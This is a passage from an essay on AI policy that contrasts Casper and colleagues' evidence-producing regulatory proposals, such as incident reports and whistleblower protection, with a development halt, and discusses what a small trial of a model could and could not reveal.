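Casper and colleagues' proposal is also milder than a halt. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Supporters of these measures don't need to rely on a mere possibility, because the measures impose little burden compared with a halt and would be useful even if AI turned out to be fairly safe. The measures also make it more likely that somebody will describe a threat while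 there is still time to act.

The divided board could follow the same approach by starting with a small trial, keeping the weights secret, and agreeing in advance on what would end it. Within a few months, the trial would probably reveal misbehaviour that is common and easy to see in transcripts, but it would reveal very little about harms that take decades to build up or appear only when millions of people use the model.
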